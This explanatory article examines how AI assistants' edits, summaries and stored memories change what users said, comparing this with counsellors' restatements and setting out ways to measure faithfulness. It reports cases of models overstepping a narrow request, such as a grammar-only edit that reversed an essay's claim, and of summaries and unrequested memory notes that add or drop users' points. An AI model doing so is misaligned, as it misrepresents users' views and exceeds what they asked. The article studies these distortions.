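# How AI assistants' paraphrases and summaries change what users said

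## What an assistant does when it restates someone's words

A restatement is any version of a person's words that someone else produces, such as an edit, a paraphrase, a summary or a reflection (a reply that tells a speaker what the listener heard). AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often restate users' words when they polish emails, shorten reports, open a reply by repeating the user's problem, or keep notes on users between conversations. The language models behind them, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text, write fluently enough that a restatement can depart from the original without looking wrong. The person may then send it, repeat it or come to believe it.

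An assistant can change a lot when it restates a message in one sentence. In an invented example, a user writes, "I'm tired of organising everything for Mum. My brother helps sometimes, he's got the kids. I might be overreacting. I don't want to stop, I just want to be asked how I am." The assistant replies, "You resent your brother for leaving your mother's care to you, and you want to set boundaries." Very little of that reply is in the message, though none of it is absurd and a friend might have guessed the same.

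### The kinds of change

| Kind of change | What happens | In the invented pair |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A point in the original is missing | The brother's help, his children and the wish "to be asked how I am" all disappear |
| Addition | A claim appears that the original does not contain | "Set boundaries" |
| Lost hedge | A marker of doubt, such as "might" or "perhaps", drops out | "I might be overreacting" has no counterpart |
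| Moved emphasis | A side point becomes the main point, or the reverse | The brother has one mild sentence in the message and is the main subject of the reply |
| New emotion label | The restater names a feeling that the speaker did not name | "Tired" becomes "resent" |
| Opinion shift | The text favours or opposes something more, or less, than the original did | A forgiving view of the brother becomes a hostile one |
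| Changed voice | The wording habits that mark a text as one person's give way to others | "Mum" becomes "your mother", and four loose sentences become one composed one |
| Changed narrative stance | The narrator moves from inside the events to looking back on them, or the reverse | Hardly visible in so short a message |

The reply does the most damage by both omitting the user's statement "I don't want to stop" and adding "set boundaries", which most people would take to mean doing less. Anyone who relied on the reply to advise the user would address the wrong problem, because the user only wanted to be asked how they are.

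A paraphrase can drop a hedge while keeping every other fact. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, describe a radiology report that listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation of a finding. A language model's paraphrase attributed the finding to the disease. The researchers tested five models, and most raised the certainty of a text 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

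Opinion shift is separate from a change in certainty, though one rewrite can easily produce both. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measure opinion shift by scoring each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and subtracting the original's score from the rewrite's. In their example, an "improve" button turns a post suggesting that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalising education into a call to "embrace the potential of AI", which is more favourable and also drops the hedge "might". If the post scored 0.6 and the rewrite 0.9 (the numbers are invented), the opinion shift would be +0.3.

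An edit can change the narrative stance. Suppose the user had asked for one and received "Looking back, I realise how much of Mum's care had fallen to me." This describes a situation the user was still in as if it were over and had taught them something. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three models rewrite 300 personal stories and found this kind of drift, with fewer constructions like "I walked" or "I saw" and more phrases like "looking back". Smaller edits can also change the voice. One rewrite turned "I can't stop crying" into "I cannot stop crying", which means the same but sounds much calmer.

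Some departures from the original are deliberate. Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Self*, studied a tool that rewrites a person's account of a stressful experience in more constructive terms, so that "I'm a complete failure" over a missed deadline might become "a setback". Most of their 28 participants felt less negative emotion after reading the new version. They also had less of a sense that the text was their own, and found it less authentic. A perfectly faithful restatement would have defeated the tool's purpose, so anyone judging faithfulness has to know what the restatement was for.

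### Why a restatement has to infer something

People ordinarily add to a speaker's words in order to understand them, so a faithful restatement can't be defined as one that adds nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, as involving reasoning that goes beyond the facts about which expressions a speaker used and what they mean. Almost every line of the invented message requires this reasoning. "He's got the kids" gives a fact about the brother, and nearly any listener will take it as an excuse for him, though the user never calls it one. "Sometimes" suggests "not often" without strictly ruling out "often". The last sentence doesn't specify whether the brother, Mum or anyone at all should do the asking. A reply of "you'd like your brother to ask how you are" would settle that question, while "you'd like someone to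 ask" would leave it open.

A restatement that is shorter than the original also has to leave something out. "You're tired of organising everything for your mum. You don't want to stop, but you'd like someone to ask how you are" is far better than the first reply, but it still drops the brother and the worry about overreacting. That hardly matters in a sympathetic answer, but in a note that the user plans to show the brother, the sentence that excuses him may be the one to keep.

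Inferred intent is what the restater takes the person to mean, want or feel beyond what they said. "You resent your brother" is inferred intent if the user never said so. It may still be correct, and the user might feel found out on reading it. Comparing the two texts can show whether the original words support a claim, but not whether the claim is true of the person. Counsellors make guesses of this kind on purpose, and AI laboratories publish guidance on when their models should make them. Conversation analysts, who study recorded talk, call a turn that restates another speaker's words a formulation, a usage that goes back to Heritage and Watson's *Formulations as conversational objects* (1979).

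### Who can notice the change

If some inference is unavoidable, it matters a good deal whether anyone can catch a bad one, and that varies with how the restatement came about.

People check an assistant's edits of their writing lightly, even though this should be the safest case, since they have both texts and know what they meant. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked people in the UK to write a paragraph giving a political opinion. A model then wrote another version from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the writers had to edit this version until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own. Readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI judged the writers behind the AI versions to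 be more confident and more extreme in their views. Warning a further group of writers about such effects made no reliable difference to how often they edited or which version they chose.

Carelessness may not be the whole explanation. In about half of the cases where writers preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own had. Some may have found better words for what they thought. Their readers could not tell whether this had happened, since a reader normally sees only the final text.

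A user who asks for only a small edit still needs to check the result. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise student essays about self-driving cars under various instructions. One student had argued that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps" America was not ready. A Claude model told to correct only the grammar reversed the first claim, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and dropped the "perhaps". A writer checking only the punctuation could easily miss both changes. The models in this experiment generally also had an expert's comments on the draft, which may account for some of the changes beyond grammar.

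An assistant may also reflect the user's words back unasked, as in the invented reply. Both versions are then on the screen, and usually only the user sees them. But the user came for help and has little reason to proofread a sentence of sympathy. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, and found reflective summaries in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. These people came forward because something had gone wrong, so the share may be different in ordinary use. The figure also includes both accurate and inaccurate summaries.

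The change is hardest to notice when the assistant stores a summary in place of the original. ChatGPT, for example, keeps "memories", short notes about a user that feed into later conversations. Users can review and delete these notes, but they have to look for them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memories and found no user request for 96% of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 95.36%, for 7,051 memory updates.

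Most of the stored notes were sound. Using a language model to rate them against each user's history, Dash and colleagues found that 77% repeated or paraphrased something the user had written and 14% followed logically from it, while 5% had weak support and 4% had none. Some of the low ratings were probably unfair, because the rating model could not see files that users had uploaded. The doubtful notes tend to be small and plausible. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and the memory became "User likes Nirvana." (The user may have been buying a present.)

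Qualifiers are easy to lose in the same way. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) gives the example of a programmer's instruction to "use type hints everywhere" (type hints are labels in code that state what kind of value to expect). A summary kept the preference for type hints but dropped "everywhere". If an assistant had stored the invented reply about the brother, every later conversation about the family could start from resentment, without the words that excuse him.

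### How researchers measure the changes

Nobody can compare thousands of restatements with their originals by eye, so researchers rely on a few standard tools.

A text embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists, treated as vectors. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), which each have length 5, it is 24/25, or 0.96. It is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones.

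In van Nuenen's study, the average similarity between story and rewrite was 0.90, 0.85 and 0.84 for the three models, against 0.22 for random pairs of texts. The paper treats this as confirmation that the content survived, which seems too generous. The comparison with random pairs shows that a rewrite is about the same events, but a version that wrongly blamed the brother would also be about the same family. Abdulhai and colleagues used a similar embedding model and concluded nearly the opposite, that models change the meaning a great deal, because they compared the models' edits with the much smaller ones that people made to the same essays.

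Cohen's d expresses the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, which measures how much individual values vary. If original drafts average ten contractions with a standard deviation of four, and the rewrites average eight, d is −0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen's d differs from a percentage change. Van Nuenen found that average word length rose by only 8.5%, with a d of 1.50, while dashes rose by 326%, with a d of 1.12. Word length varies little from one text to another, so even a slight rise gives a large d.

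Agreement coefficients measure how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two people check 100 restatements for added emotions and agree on 80, when guessing would have produced agreement on 50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two raters and Fleiss' kappa is for more. Krippendorff's alpha is based on the same idea but can also handle ordered scales and missing ratings. The model that labelled messages for Moore and colleagues matched the human majority 77.9% of the time, which sounds high, but its kappa was 0.566. Agreement among the human raters was only slightly higher, at 0.613.

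That labelling model is a language model used as a judge, meaning that researchers give it texts and a question and record its answers as ratings. Belem and colleagues showed the judge the original and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", without saying which was which, and asked it to rate on a five-point scale which one expressed more certainty. They then repeated the question with the order reversed, and counted the pair as a tie if one answer chose the original and the other chose the rewrite.

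Belem and colleagues also compared the judge with 129 people on 240 pairs of texts, each made up of an original and a model's paraphrase or news-style version of it. The people agreed with each other rather poorly (alpha of about 0.25), so there was no firm human standard to match. Even so, the judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual, where 1 is a perfect match. The study covered only scientific and medical writing, and Belem and colleagues caution that other uses of the judge need separate validation, so it would need that for a message about Mum.

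## What counsellors' restatements do to a client's account

Counsellors restate clients' words as part of their job, and conversation analysts have studied how they do it since the 1980s. The analysts' transcripts include the client's reaction to the restatement, which a comparison of the two texts leaves out.

### Gist and upshot

In *On formal structures of practical actions* (1970), the sociologists Harold Garfinkel and Harvey Sacks used "formulating" for anything people say to describe, explain or sum up the conversation they are having. For example, "you keep interrupting me" is a formulation. According to Deppermann's *The Study of Formulations as a Key to an Interactional Semantics* (2011), Heritage and Watson later narrowed the term to restatements of other people's words, and most researchers have followed them.

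A formulation in this narrower sense preserves some of what the speaker said, deletes some and transforms the rest. *Formulations in first encounters* (Hak and de Boer, 1996) reprints one of Heritage and Watson's examples, a radio interview with the "Slimmer of the Year". The woman recalled that she looked "a matronly fifty" at college, and that during a weekend alone, life no longer seemed worth living and she "almost jumped in the river". The interviewer replied that she had been prepared to commit suicide because she was "a big fatty".

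Kurhila and Radice (2023), in *Formulation*, point out that the interviewer deletes most of the woman's story, keeps the moment at the river, and says bluntly what she had only hinted at. The interviewer also added a "because". The woman had mentioned her looks and the river one after the other, without saying that one caused the other. She answered "Yes, because" and gave a reason of her own, that she saw nothing in life to look forward to. Listeners would have heard her agree, though she never repeated the claim about her weight.

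The interviewer's reply is a gist, which summarises the speaker's words, whereas an upshot draws out something they seem to imply. In another of Heritage and Watson's examples, an interviewee said his side had never hesitated to act where freedom was under attack. The interviewer took this to mean that his side might use the law against unions again, and the interviewee objected, "Not necessarily against unions".

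For the invented message about Mum, "you're tired of organising everything" would be a gist and "so you'd like your brother to do more" would be an upshot. Anyone can check the gist by looking for the words in the message, but to check the upshot they have to decide whether the inference holds. Here it doesn't, because the user only wanted someone to ask how they were.

In *Diagnostic formulations in psychotherapy*, Antaki, Barnes and Leudar (2005) could usually tell which of the two a therapist was using, but found that both served much the same purposes. A summary can also be accurate without being a good one. Deppermann notes that there are always many correct ways to describe the same thing, so people can dispute the relevance of a formulation even when it is plainly true. For example, "Your brother helps sometimes" is true to the message about Mum but would be an odd summary of it.

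### Why clients tend to agree

Clients are expected to confirm or reject a formulation, much as they are expected to answer a question, and both people notice if the client does neither. Confirming is easier because, as Hak and de Boer explain, following Heritage and Watson, rejecting a formulation implies that the counsellor has not been keeping up and unsettles what the two have established so far.

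Hak and de Boer found no flat rejections of counsellors' restatements in the Dutch interviews they analysed, but the quality of clients' agreement varied widely. One counsellor told a woman who had trouble saying no that she was "subassertive", and asked whether she understood the word. She said "Yes", and the diagnosis stood as fact for the rest of the interview. Another client, whom the counsellor called an introvert, answered "Yes, one hundred percent" and described how things simmered in his stomach. Hak and de Boer think the man really agreed, but that the woman merely declined to object. They may be right, or she may have been answering only the question about the word. At the end of the interview she turned down assertiveness training because she didn't want to join a group, but she still didn't dispute that she needed that kind of help.

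Clients gave these bare answers almost only after a counsellor used a professional label. One client was unsure how personal to be in an evaluation she had to write for her school. The counsellor called this "a bit of a separation problem", and she said yes. When the counsellor rephrased it as "How far must I go?", the client immediately said she thought she had already gone too far.

The way a client continues after saying yes is therefore better evidence of agreement than the yes itself. In *A review of conversational practices in psychotherapy*, Vehviläinen, Peräkylä and colleagues distinguish acknowledgement and plain agreement from extended agreement, in which clients support the therapist's version with their own descriptions or stories. They treat extended agreement as the strongest sign that a client has taken on the idea.

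These findings come from close readings of a few conversations. Young, in *Problem Construction in Psychotherapy*, reviewed ten studies of how therapists and clients arrive at a definition of the problem. The four that used conversation analysis, including Hak and de Boer's, scored 0.65 to 0.7 for quality on a scale from 0 to 1, below the other six. They include little detail about how the researchers chose their recordings or checked their interpretations. Young acknowledges that readers can check some of the interpretations themselves against the long transcripts. The studies show that clients sometimes say yes without much conviction, but they can't show how often this happens.

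### How a trouble becomes a problem for therapy

The best-known criticism of therapists' restatements is Davis's *The process of problem (re)formulation in psychotherapy* (1986), which tested the feminist complaint that psychotherapy cuts women's problems off from their social causes and treats them as personal failings. Davis analysed the therapy of a woman who was having difficulties as a full-time housewife and mother. By the end, her problem had become "not being able to express her emotions openly and honestly in therapy". The therapist made this change mainly through formulations, in three stages that Young lists as definition, documentation and organisation, and the client tried to resist. The new problem would probably be more convenient for a therapist, who can't do much about who stays at home with the children.

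Each step in such a process can be small. The man whom Hak and de Boer's counsellor called an introvert first said that his trouble started with his work, although he also said that he could never say no. He felt relieved after speaking his mind to the managing director. The counsellor suggested that the tension had lifted because he had begun to "ventilate". The client agreed, and added that he sometimes blurted things out to his wife as well. The counsellor then asked whether he was an introvert, which he explained as keeping everything in and then letting it all out at once. Each formulation relied on one the client had already accepted, and together they turned a complaint about work into a character trait.

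Clients may also learn to use such labels themselves, which Hak and de Boer call protoprofessionalisation. A woman who had taken an assertiveness course two years earlier told her counsellor that she had a "negative self-image" and felt dependent, and the counsellor included both descriptions in the report. She may have learned this language on the course, though many people who have never seen a therapist also talk about their self-image.

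Antaki and colleagues looked at a more routine use of restatements, which they call diagnostic, where the therapist puts a client's history and symptoms into a usable form. They studied about nine hours of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going, and about as much humanistic therapy. One of the CBT therapists was helping a client draw up a list of problems to work on later.

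The client has been explaining that she can't get to sleep, and has moved on to her medication. She says a psychiatric nurse told her not to take the tablets after six o'clock because they are slightly stimulant, but her doctor says they aren't. She pauses for half a second, and the therapist doesn't speak. The client starts listing what she took the day before, mentioning two o'clock and then seven, while the therapist says little more than "mm". The client says she doesn't know whether the tablets are stimulant or not. Before she has finished, the therapist takes an audible breath, says "so", and asks whether one problem is "no bedtime routine" and whether they could call another one "sleep". About a third of a second later, the client says "yeah". The therapist asks whether it would be fair to write that down as problem number two.

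"Sleep" is a reasonable entry for the list, and the missing bedtime routine may well come from something the client said earlier. But the restatement leaves out the tablets, the conflicting advice and her uncertainty. Antaki and colleagues explain the deletion by the therapist's need to complete the list. It could still matter a good deal, because if the client took a tablet at seven and the nurse was right, the tablet may be one of the reasons she couldn't sleep, and nobody reading the list would know to ask about it.

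How far therapists move from a client's words also depends on their school of therapy. Weiste and Peräkylä (2013) compared 53 recorded sessions of psychoanalysis and cognitive therapy and found four types of formulation. The examples below are invented replies to the message about Mum.

| Type | What the therapist does | Where it occurred | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | Repeats the client's own description of something that seems important for the therapy | Both | "You just want to be asked how you are." |
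| Rephrasing | Gives the therapist's version, with the focus on the client's inner experience | Both | "You feel taken for granted." |
| Relocating | Connects the experience to another time or place | Psychoanalysis only | "As when you were small, and nobody asked then either." |
| Exaggerating | Recasts the client's words as something plainly implausible | Cognitive therapy only | "So if you took one weekend off, the whole family would collapse." |

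Most formulations invite agreement, but Kurhila and Radice note that exaggerated ones seem to invite disagreement. One client felt indebted to her mother, who wanted humble children and wouldn't accept criticism. The therapist overstated the mother's attitude until it sounded ridiculous, and the client disagreed, as the therapist apparently intended. Hardly anything in the client's account would support such a restatement, but it need not mislead anyone who recognises the exaggeration.

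### Restating requests in a text chat

Counselling by text chat is the closest human counterpart to an exchange with an AI assistant, since both sides have only written messages to go on. *Do I understand you right then?* (Thell, 2022) analysed 56 anonymous chats between members of the public and social workers in a Swedish municipality. In 26 of them, the social worker responded to the opening request by restating it. In about a third of the 56, they answered immediately, and in the rest they asked for more information.

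Every restatement served to check understanding, and some also recast the request in the terms social services use. A divorced mother wrote that she needed help with a custody agreement. She had agreed to joint custody on condition that the child lived with her, but the father now said he would travel away with the child. The social worker's restatement left out the divorce, the father's claim and her question about rights and obligations. It said that "you and the child's other parent" had joint custody and had agreed where the child would live, and that she wanted a legally binding agreement. She answered "yes", and the social worker told her that she and the other parent could get help making such an agreement.

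Thell explains that social services are not supposed to take one parent's side, and the social worker's even-handed version may well have been the right basis for advice. But it changed the mother's account, from one in which the father was threatening to break an oral agreement to one in which both parents had paperwork to do.

Another user was a student with no right to a grant or loan, no money in the bank and no hope of finding a job. The social worker summed this up as having no "other income or money", which is close to the official condition for financial assistance. The user replied "exactly so" and mentioned living at a girlfriend's expense. Here the summary probably helped, because it connected the user's situation to a benefit they might be able to claim.

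Other restatements cleared up an ambiguity. One user was worried about "a relative" and later mentioned "my friend". When the social worker's restatement referred to two people, the user explained that they were the same person. A few restatements showed sympathy. A 17-year-old with problems at home wanted to contact social services openly but didn't dare. The social worker first advised on contacting them anonymously and offered a telephone number. When the user repeated the worry, the social worker wrote that it felt "scary to contact" them but that the user felt they should. The user confirmed this and the conversation recovered.

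Thell reports that misunderstandings were not rare when social workers answered immediately, without first restating what the user had said. One user wanted old records but couldn't remember where the family had lived at the time, and the social worker advised asking the municipality the family had lived in.

Users in Thell's study corrected most of the restatements that dealt with an ambiguity, but never rejected one that recast their request. This may be because a misunderstood detail is easy to correct with a reply like "no, it's the same friend". A mother who reads that she and her ex-husband have joint custody can't point to anything false, even if the restatement leaves out her complaint. Thell also suggests that the recast versions signalled that the user might qualify for help, which would have given users a good reason to accept them. Some users were doubtless content with the new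 version. Thell interviewed the social workers but not the anonymous users, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Simple and complex reflections

The social workers in Thell's study had trained in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that tries to draw out people's own reasons for changing. It relies heavily on reflections. People who code its sessions call a reflection simple if it adds little or no meaning to what the client said, and complex if it adds substantial meaning.

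"You're tired of doing all the organising" would be a simple reflection of the message about Mum. "It would be easier to carry on if someone noticed how much you do" would be a complex one, because the user never said that being noticed would make it easier. It is a fair guess, and many people would be glad to hear it. But "You resent your brother" is also a complex reflection. A reflection counts as complex if the counsellor has added something, whether or not the addition is any good.

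The distinction also doesn't capture omissions. "Your brother helps sometimes, and he's got the kids" adds nothing to the message but leaves out the person who wrote it. The sympathetic reply to the 17-year-old stayed close to the user's own words, and Thell remarks on how little it changed beyond presenting the situation as thoughts and feelings. But it dropped the user's age and the problems at home, which a social worker would presumably most need to know about. Perhaps the social worker came back to them later. A rater judging whether a reflection is faithful has to check for omissions separately.

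### The dispute over non-directive therapy

In non-directive therapy, which the American psychologist Carl Rogers developed in the 1940s, the therapist reflects the client's feelings rather than advising or interpreting, so that the client leads. Critics reply that reflecting also steers the client. The transcripts partly support them, since every restatement keeps some of what the client said and drops the rest. Antaki and colleagues add that the form of a paraphrase "masks the non-neutrality" of the therapist's description, because the therapist seems to be repeating the client's own words. Thell describes recasting as a subtle way for social workers to exercise their institution's power.

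None of this shows how much a strictly non-directive therapist would steer. Antaki and colleagues analysed their recordings of humanistic sessions, which probably come closest to what Rogers had in mind, together with those of CBT sessions and did not compare the two.

Defenders of therapists' restatements can accept that they change the client's account and argue that this is the purpose of therapy. Vehviläinen and colleagues describe one goal of therapy as challenging clients' present understanding and offering them a new one. In psychodynamic therapy, the new understanding is meant to make clients conscious of more of their experience, and in cognitive therapy it is meant to make their thinking more realistic. A therapist who only repeated the client's words would be no more useful than Yang and colleagues' rewriting tool would be if it returned text unchanged.

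Offering a new perspective is a good reason to change a client's account, but a weaker reason to attribute the change to the client. Vehviläinen and colleagues distinguish formulations, in which therapists claim to be restating what the client said, from reinterpretations, in which they openly present a view of their own. "I wonder whether you resent your brother" and "so you resent your brother" contain the same guess. The client can reject the first as someone else's idea, but rejecting the second means arguing about what they just said. Therapists who want to offer a new perspective can nearly always present it as their own.

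Defenders can also argue that restatements help people disclose more. Beach and Dixson (2001), in *Revealing moments*, analysed a health interview in which a patient first said that everything was going well at home. She later revealed an affair and told a health professional for the first time that her grandfather and brother had molested her as a child. Beach and Dixson think the interviewer's repeated restatements helped by showing that she was listening without judging. This is plausible, but they analysed only one interview and had nothing to compare it with, so the patient might have disclosed these things anyway.

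Keeping an interpretation private can be worse than stating it. Hak and de Boer describe a man in a sheltered home who asked to go back to a psychiatric hospital. He complained of a pain in his head and said that traffic and birdsong kept him from resting. The nurse said there would be even more birds in the countryside, and the man agreed. The nurse's report said that "he pretends that he is not well", a conclusion the nurse never put to him. The woman whose counsellor called her subassertive at least heard the word and could have objected. A user whose assistant stores a mistaken note about them is more like the man than the woman, unless they think to look at the note.

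### What helps a client correct a restatement

The defence that clients can correct a restatement holds only if the counsellor gives them a real chance to do so. Training helps less than one might expect, because it can teach counsellors to steer as well as to listen. The Swedish social workers told Thell that they used reflections to show that they were listening and to check their understanding, but also to lead the conversation subtly in a particular direction. They knew they were doing this, whereas Antaki and colleagues suspect that many therapists don't realise they are shaping an account when they think they are only collecting facts. Thell recommends particular care with restatements that put a request into institutional terms, which are also the ones that users never rejected.

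In a face-to-face session, a pause can reveal a doubt that the client doesn't express. In an example from Antaki and colleagues, a client said he had fewer visions at his parents' house because there were more people to talk to and more to do. The therapist concluded that the visions came mostly when he was alone with nothing to do. The client took 1.2 seconds to say "yeah", and Antaki and colleagues think he may have been reluctant to accept what the therapist was leading up to. A therapist who notices such a delay can ask about it. In a text chat, a delay may only mean that the user is reading or typing, and an AI assistant generally receives only the finished message.

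The counsellor's next turn also matters. Beach and Dixson found that the interviewer in the interview they studied regularly restated something, got the patient's confirmation, and then changed the subject. A patient who had second thoughts would have had to return to the earlier subject. If the client disagrees with a restatement, the therapist can drop it and continue from the client's version, or press the point and risk a longer disagreement.

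A general request for confirmation is a weak safeguard. The social worker in the custody case ended by asking "do I understand you right then?", and the mother still approved a version that left out her complaint. It would probably have worked better to ask about the doubtful part, for instance whether she wanted an agreement with the father or advice on what to do if he took the child away.

Antaki and colleagues describe a therapist who wanted to know how a man had come to be on a psychiatric ward, and in particular whether he was there by compulsion. He had told her about kicking someone in the face. She restated this more gently, asking whether he was saying that he had ended up there because he hit the person who took him to court. He corrected her, saying that was "a different guy". She didn't need that detail, and her real question was still unanswered. She let it pass, and at the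 very end of the session asked him directly whether he was there under a section of the Mental Health Act.

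## Checking a summary against what the person said

Someone checking a summary or a stored note usually has only the two texts and can't ask the person what they meant, as a counsellor can ask a client. The checker must first decide what the summary should be faithful to, then split both texts into small claims and count how many of the summary's claims the original supports and how many of the original's points the summary keeps. Hedges, attribution and emphasis need a separate check afterwards, because the counts can miss changes to them.

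### Choosing the standard

Under the strictest standard, a claim passes only if the person said it, in the same or equivalent words. Two people who know nothing about the speaker can apply this standard and should mostly agree. It suits records and stored notes, where a wrong guess about someone's feelings can last a long time. But it also rejects good guesses. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes a user who asks ChatGPT for help with a short email requesting sick leave. A model could plausibly infer the user's role at work, their relationship with their manager and something about their health. The standard would reject all three inferences, even if they were right, because the user mentioned none of these things.

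Another standard is the meaning the speaker confirms. Only the user can settle whether they meant "he's got the kids" as an excuse for their brother. This is the natural standard for an email sent under the user's name, since a new version may depart from the draft and still express what they meant. But people confirm too easily, as the mother in Thell's study did. It is safer to ask an open question, such as how the user feels about their brother, before they see the summary.

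The checker can also ask the speaker to summarise their own message or rank their points, again before they see the assistant's version. This takes more effort, and people may summarise the message they wish they had written, but it is the best way to learn which point mattered most. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, a study of errors in summaries of chats with AI assistants, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) conclude that what a summary needs to include depends entirely on the user.

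For notes about a person, it seems sensible to combine the standards by default, judging added claims by the speaker's literal words and missing points by how the speaker ranked them, because this puts the burden of proof on whoever adds something.

### Counting the claims

A claim here is the smallest statement that could be true or false by itself. The message about Mum contains six claims: the user is tired of organising everything for her, the brother helps sometimes, he has the kids, the user might be overreacting, the user doesn't want to stop, and the user wants someone to ask how they are.

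Support is the fraction of the summary's claims that the user's message supports. The reply about resentment ("You resent your brother for leaving your mother's care to you, and you want to set boundaries") makes four claims: the user cares for their mother, the brother leaves that care to them, the user resents him, and the user wants to set boundaries. The message supports only the first, so support is 1/4. Coverage is the fraction of the message's points that the summary keeps, which here is 1/6.

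A milder summary would be "You're tired of organising everything for your mum, though your brother helps sometimes." Both of its claims are in the message, so its support is 1.0, but its coverage is 2/6.

If the speaker has ranked the points, each point counts according to its weight. Suppose the user gives a weight of 3 to the wish to be asked how they are, and a weight of 1 to every other point. The weights add up to 8, and those of the points kept in the milder summary add up to 2.

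| Summary | Support | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resentful reply | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| The milder summary | 2/2 | 2/6 | 2/8 |
| "You'd like someone to ask how you are." | 1/1 | 1/6 | 3/8 |

The milder summary contains nothing false, but it misses the main point. A one-sentence summary of only the main point scores higher on weighted coverage, though it would be a poor note to show the brother.

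These scores depend on the checker's judgment. A lenient checker might accept "your brother leaves it to you" as a fair reading of "organising everything", which would double the resentful reply's support to 0.5. A checker who treated everything before the comma as a single claim would find two claims, both unsupported, and score its support as 0. Partial matches also require judgment, since the reply includes the organising but leaves out the tiredness. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the systems that store assistants' memories, gives half a point for partial matches. Under that rule, the reply's coverage would halve to 0.5/6. Checkers should therefore agree on how to split the texts before they score anything, and report the counts along with the fractions.

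It is also better to keep support and coverage separate, because different summaries can get the same combined score. Chen and colleagues combine versions of the two in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The milder summary would get an F1 of 0.5. A summary with support and coverage of 0.5 each would get the same score, and half of its claims would be unsupported.

### Hedges, attribution and emphasis

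A checker who matches claims by topic may count "You're overreacting" as covering "I might be overreacting". Comparing the small words in every matched pair, such as "might", "sometimes" and "just", helps catch such differences.

A summary misattributes a statement when it credits the statement to the wrong speaker or presents it as fact. Ramnath and colleagues call the second error viewpoint distortion and found it in 20.8% of the summaries they examined. In one of their examples, an assistant says it is looking up a recipe, and the summary states that it began looking one up, which nobody could know from reading the chat. They consider the error acceptable when little is at stake, but a problem in records such as a bank's notes on a conversation with a client. If a woman says her brother helps sometimes, the note "Her brother rarely helps" presents her view as fact and also makes it harsher.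 "She says her brother helps sometimes" keeps her wording and shows that this is her account, which her brother might dispute.

Summaries can also add reasons the person never gave. Ramnath and colleagues give the example of a summary stating that someone asked for a steak recipe "probably because they were hungry". The radio interviewer made a more hurtful error of this kind with the "because" about the Slimmer of the Year.

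A checker can compare emphasis by looking at what each text begins with, covers at greatest length, and ends with. Ramnath and colleagues found that summaries most often skipped turns from the middle of a conversation, and that invented material tended to come at the end of the summary, where the model often added a closing comment. A checker short of time could start with those two places.

### How automatic checks work

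The crudest automatic check counts how many of the summary's words also appear in the original. The summary "You want to stop organising everything for Mum" would score high because every word except "you" is in the message, even though it means the opposite of what the user wrote. Embedding similarity, which compares overall meaning, has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

An entailment model is a program trained on pairs of sentences that people have labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To measure support, the checker gives the model the original as the first text and each of the summary's claims as the second. The model should label "your brother helps sometimes" as implied, "you want to stop" as contradicted, and "you resent your brother" as neither. To measure coverage, the checker swaps the texts and tests whether the summary implies each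 point in the original. Conversation is difficult for these models because so much of its meaning, such as who "he" is, depends on earlier turns.

Another way to check a summary is question answering. A model writes questions based on the summary, answers them from both texts, and compares the answers. To test coverage, it writes questions based on the original and answers them from the summary. The question "What does the user want?" gets the answer "to be asked how they are" from the message and "to set boundaries" from the resentful reply, so comparing the answers reveals the substitution. But a badly chosen question can hide an error. "Whom does the user resent?" assumes that the user resents someone, so a model answering it from the message may well pick the brother as the most likely candidate.

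The third method gives a language model the original and one claim at a time, and has it judge whether the original supports the claim, ideally with a quotation as evidence. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) compared several methods on summaries of chat conversations. Scoring each fact separately with a language model and averaging the results worked best, and methods that did not use a language model did much worse. The paper also notes that language models tend to overestimate faithfulness, but *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which tested summaries of hotel descriptions and reviews, found that some models marked too many errors and others too few.

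### How well automatic checks do

Ramnath and colleagues tested something close to an assistant summarising a user. They had Llama 3.3 summarise 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant. Two trained annotators checked every summary for ten kinds of error, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They found that 70.3% of the summaries misrepresented the conversation at least once, counting mistakes such as turns in the wrong order, and 29.7% skipped a whole turn. The strictest test counted any missing detail as an error, and 73.4% failed it, but hardly any useful summary would pass.

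They then asked other language models to find the errors. The table gives the models' balanced accuracy for whole summaries, which is the average of the share of flawed summaries a model flagged and the share of sound ones it passed. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Kind of error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped turn | 83% | 60% |
| Speech presented as fact | 78% | 57% |
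| Added explanation | 73% | 73% |
| Wrong speaker | 71% | 73% |
| Added statement | 63% | 65% |
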